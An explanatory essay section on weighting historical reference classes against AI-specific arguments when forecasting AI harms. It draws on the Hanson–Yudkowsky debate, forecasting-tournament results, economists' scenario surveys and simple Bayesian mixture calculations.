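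## How forecasters should weight the record

Stress tests over several generations of models will take years, but insurers, finance ministries and charities that fund safety research need to estimate now how likely AI is to do serious harm. They can draw on how earlier technologies turned out and on arguments about AI itself. Forecasters have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much weight to give each.

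### Reference class tennis

In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether anyone could take an outside view of AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said nobody could, because no past case was similar enough. The outside view had worked for Kahneman's school curriculum because the right comparison was obvious. Someone who has to invent a comparison class usually has an answer in mind already, and tends to pick a class that supports it and remember the cases that fit.

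Hanson had proposed grouping AI with all the other events that someone predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. We could then count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought this was a clear example of choosing a class to suit the answer. Hanson (2005) replied that reasoning from the details of a case goes wrong so often that a rough comparison with other cases usually does much better. Simple formulas often predict better than experts' intuition, even though they omit a lot.

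Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he gives an example with three players.

| Player | Class that AI belongs to | What the class predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil | Nothing much, since such beliefs have supposedly never come true |
| Hanson | Jumps in the speed of growth, such as farming and industry | An economy that doubles every week or two |
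| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Change so large that cautious forecasts look "pathetically overconservative" |

Hanson's reference class will look right if the economy takes off, and taw's will if nothing happens, but forecasters can't choose between them now using an outcome they don't yet know.

A forecaster who accepts Hanson's reference class still has a lot of freedom in what to predict. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. This record contains only three jumps, each of which made growth between 57 and 267 times as fast. Another jump in that range would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months, which is still longer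 than Hanson's extrapolation.

Yudkowsky contrasts forecasting AI with forecasting when students will finish their homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they had with similar work before. A forecaster who has seen this many times can reasonably ignore a student's explanation of why this essay will be different, because the same habits probably cause the delay each time. But the students' optimism gives us no reason to ignore arguments about AI that improves itself.

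Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought outside and inside views were ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose value is widely known and inside views using longer chains of inference about what is going on underneath. He suggested checking how well people had done in the past when they reasoned with ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair test, and it should also apply to people who expect "adaptation" to prevent harm from AI.

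The term "outside view" has also become vague. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, found that people used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, going by gut feeling and dismissing anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and worried that the good evidence for reference class forecasting made the other uses look scientific. He recommends naming the method instead, and calling it an analogy when the cases are few or the similarity is loose. Most versions of the track-record argument are analogies by that standard. A critical reviewer of the post still finds the old distinction useful and would ask people what they mean by the term.

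Reference class tennis can't be a fatal objection, though, because ordinary forecasting questions also fit many classes. To estimate the chance that a country will have a coup next year, a forecaster could count past coups in the region, in poor countries, or after disputed elections. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments included many questions of this kind, and the best forecasters did consistently well, so they must have chosen their classes sensibly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

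But people who answer such questions learn the results within hours, months or a few years, so they find out if they keep choosing bad reference classes. Nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting the long-run effects of AI.

### Rules that are almost always right

A forecaster can build an excellent record while knowing very little. Scott Alexander describes a security guard who ignores every noise because it has always been the wind, and a futurist who denies that any new invention will change much. He calls their rules "heuristics that almost always work". Each is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the rule carved on it would be right just as often. The guard is wrong only when there are burglars, which is when he is needed.

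Scoring forecasts doesn't always expose this. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results, so lower is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a volcano erupts once in 1,000 years. One adviser says 0% every year. Another studies the lava and says 0% in most years but 30% in ten years when it looks strange, including the year of the eruption. Their scores are

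first adviser: 1² ÷ 1,000 = 0.0010

second adviser: (9 × 0.3² + 0.7²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0013.

The adviser who never looked at the volcano gets the better score. The second adviser did exaggerate, since only one warning in ten came true, and would have scored slightly better than the first by saying 10% instead. Still, islanders who left at every warning would have spent ten years in a thousand away and survived the eruption. The Brier score counts a false alarm and a missed eruption as the same kind of error, but for the islanders a missed eruption is far worse.

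"New technologies turn out fine" may be a rule of this sort. It is a reasonable starting point, because anyone who expected a catastrophe from every invention would do far worse. But agreement among people who all rely on it adds little evidence. Alexander imagines someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, consults several experts who all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. If the experts were only applying the rule, that person should have stayed at 99.9%.

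### A tournament scored three years later

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success on AI. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.1% and 12%.

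In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Both groups had greatly underestimated what would happen in AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
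|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate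 on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

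A rule that predicts no change can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. It won overall, much as the first adviser did with the volcano, because most of the world changes slowly. A forecaster therefore has to decide, without help from the overall scores, whether a question about AI in 2050 is more like one about the price of hydrogen or one about the Mathematical Olympiad.

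The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risk were all close to zero, so we can't judge extinction estimates by who forecast best. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks and their fame therefore don't establish whether their 0.38% extinction estimate is too low or right. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

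### What forecasters have missed since

Later forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low as well. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, argued that it might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his and others' forecasts with what happened over the next eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only a little. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would first solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Problem was about 2054. AI produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of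 2027.

The same forecasters were right about the economy. Like most of them, Todd expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and it has had little. So far, precedent has been a good guide to how quickly AI changes national statistics but a poor guide to how quickly AI improves.

Todd's explanation of his own errors is useful to anyone who wants to blend the two. AI began improving faster in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the new pace and the earlier one. The faster pace continued. Such a compromise is reasonable at first, but forecasters have to adjust it as results come in. Todd says his forecasts improved once he made this correction in late 2025.

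Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was another underestimate, on a cybersecurity test where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

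Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that the forecasters who best predicted AI's abilities did so by extending straight lines on graphs. Their political forecasts have gone wrong, though. They expected China to bring its AI laboratories under central control by the middle of 2026, but its main developers are still competing with each other. Forecasters also can't predict how the public will react to a serious accident by extending a graph of test scores.

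The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one survey, panellists rated how much AI will have mattered by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Experts therefore think AI is about as likely to rank with or above agriculture as to rank with electricity, the usual comparison in the continuity view. Superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89.

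The survey contains another underestimate. Experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes another survey, which asked about a catastrophe like the one in the 2022 tournament, in which AI causes the deaths of a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate answers for two scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were as follows.

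| AI causes such a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid AI progress might also have weak regulation or a bitter contest between governments, and these could cause part of the extra danger. Alexander illustrates the problem with an election. If forecasters think the economy will probably be bad after a Democratic victory, the reason may be that a bad economy would help the Democrats win.

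### Mixing two hypotheses

A forecaster who can't decide whether AI belongs with past technologies can make a forecast for each possibility and weight the two:

chance of harm = (1 − c) × chance if AI leaves the old protections in place + c × chance if AI removes them,

where c is the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that AI removes them. Suppose that some serious harm has a 1% chance of happening if AI is like past technologies and a 20% chance if it isn't, and that c is 25%. The total is

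0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

All of these inputs are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Credence that AI removes the protections | Harm if it leaves them | Harm if it removes them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 20% | 5.75% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 1% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| 50% | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |

In the first row, 5 of the 5.75 percentage points come from the possibility that AI is different. Making the historical record look ten times safer, as in the second row, hardly changes the answer. Debates about whether past technologies were harmless are mostly about the smallest number in the calculation.

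More past successes usually can't change the 25% either. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI removes the protections ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't).

Looms, railways and computers would have turned out the same whether or not AI later removed what protected people from them. The record is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A forecaster who starts with 25% credence that AI will remove those protections has odds of 1 to 3, and the odds stay at 1 to 3 however many harmless inventions the record contains.

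The past does count against claims about new technologies in general. If someone gives AI a 25% chance of breaking the old pattern because they think one new technology in four does, then about 25 of the last hundred should have broken it, and finding none would be strong evidence against their view. Hanson's class of supposedly unprecedented events could also help set the starting figure, because it would show how often such claims have come true. But if a critic's 25% rests on something specific to AI, such as its ability to do newly created jobs, the history of earlier technologies can't refute it.

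A single test of AI itself can shift the credence more than any number of further cases like the telephone. Suppose testers check whether a safeguard that worked on one generation of models still works on the next two. The forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of failing if AI removes the old protections and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the safeguard fails, the odds triple to 1 to 1, the credence rises to 50% and the chance of harm rises to 10.5%. If it holds, the odds halve to 1 to 6, the credence falls to about 14% and the chance of harm falls to 3.7%.

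Forecasters should publish the parts of the calculation along with the total, because very different estimates can produce the same total. Someone who gives only a 5% chance that AI removes the protections, but thinks harm would then be 96% likely, also arrives at 5.75%. This second forecaster would learn most from evidence about whether AI removes the protections, while the first also needs to work out how likely harm would be if it did.

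### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate these parts for the American economy. Its survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, and forecast the economy both overall and within each scenario.

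In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of that kind, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The average economist put the chances at about 39% for the slow scenario, 47% for the moderate and 14% for the rapid.

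One question was what share of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. It is now about 62%, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to stay there. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary (2026), the economists' median forecast was 58% overall and 55% if progress is rapid. We can check whether these fit together. If x is the average forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, then

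0.86 × x + 0.14 × 55% = 58%,

which makes x about 58.5%. That is plausible, since it lies a little above the overall figure and well above the rapid one.

The check can only be rough, because medians don't have to average out in this way. Suppose three economists each think slow and rapid progress are equally likely. The first forecasts 60% if progress is slow and 40% if it is rapid, the second 62% and 58%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median forecast is 60% for slow progress and 50% for rapid, and the average of those is 55%. But averaging each economist's two forecasts gives overall forecasts of 50%, 60% and 50%, with a median of 50%.

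In the same equation, if the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%, participation in 2050 would fall only from 58% to about 56.7%. If the chance stayed at 14% but participation in the rapid scenario were 30% instead of 55%, the overall figure would drop to 54.5%. The forecast therefore depends more on what people believe very capable AI will do than on how soon they expect it. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what such AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve.

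Many economists relied on the historical record when they forecast AI's economic effects. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and some said that no developed economy had ever sustained growth of 10% a year. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050, if AI progress is rapid, was 3.5%. At that rate an economy doubles in about twenty years, whereas Hanson's reference class of past growth jumps gives a doubling time of weeks. The economists' reference class and Hanson's overlap in the period since 1730, and most of the difference comes from whether one also counts the invention of farming.

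The comparison with the past is weakest in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues note that a participation rate of 55% has a precedent from before women entered the workforce in large numbers. But participation was low then because many women did unpaid work at home, and employers still needed everyone they hired. If AI did most work as cheaply and reliably as people, participation might be low because employers no longer needed people. The same rate might therefore not be compatible with rising wages in 2050, as it was in 1955.

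Slow adoption could still justify the economists' forecast, since the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The economists also weren't very sure of their forecast, giving an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 45.5% and 61%.

The scenario probabilities can also be combined with the expert panel's estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid. If the figure for moderate progress, m, lies somewhere between them, the total is

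0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × m + 0.14 × 10%,

or between 3.1% and 6.9%. This borrows numbers from two different groups of people and treats medians as if they were averages, so it shows only the rough size of the answer. Nearly all of the uncertainty in it comes from the moderate scenario, which the economists thought most likely.

### A procedure

Someone who has to forecast a particular harm from AI could go about it in this order.

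1. **Write a separate question for each harm.** Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. The record of earlier technologies makes that figure quite believable, because aircraft, dams and chemical plants have all killed more than 50 people at once. The same record is much less informative about extinction. The wording also has to match what the forecaster wants to know. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that it had presented panellists' guesses about how the panel would later vote as if they were probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute revised it.

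2. **List several reference classes before working out what any of them implies.** This makes it harder to choose the class that gives a welcome answer. *Model combination and adjustment* (2013) is one source of the advice to speak of "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view. For the 50-death question, the classes might include industrial accidents, failures of widely used software and attacks on power grids. If they give very different rates, the forecaster should report the range. A trend and a no-change forecast belong on the list too, since most individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat them.

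3. **Say what protected people in each class, and how likely AI is to remove that protection.** That probability is the c of the mixture, and each harm needs its own. Someone might reasonably put it at 10% for accidents in factories, where people can still shut down the equipment, and at 50% for AI systems that act on their own.

4. **Choose indicators in advance.** For each one, the forecaster writes down a date, the result that would count, and how likely that result is under each hypothesis. An indicator that is equally likely under both can be dropped from the list, however dramatic it would be. Good indicators for jobs would follow newly created tasks and the pay of people who do them, because total employment could look healthy for years under either hypothesis.

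Several people should do this independently and then take the median, which was the most reliable way to improve accuracy in the tournament. They should write down their numbers before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise they may all repeat the same rule of thumb, and their agreement will look like more evidence than it is.

Forecasters should also track their own errors. *The Outside View isn't magic* distinguishes errors that come from an incomplete model, which tend to disappear as people see more cases and refine the model, from errors that come from human biases, which more data seldom corrects. Todd's forecasts improved after he compared them with results, so at least some of his errors came from an incomplete model. A forecaster who has underestimated AI's abilities three years in a row should raise the next estimate, without assuming that forecasts of unemployment or war need to move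 in the same direction.
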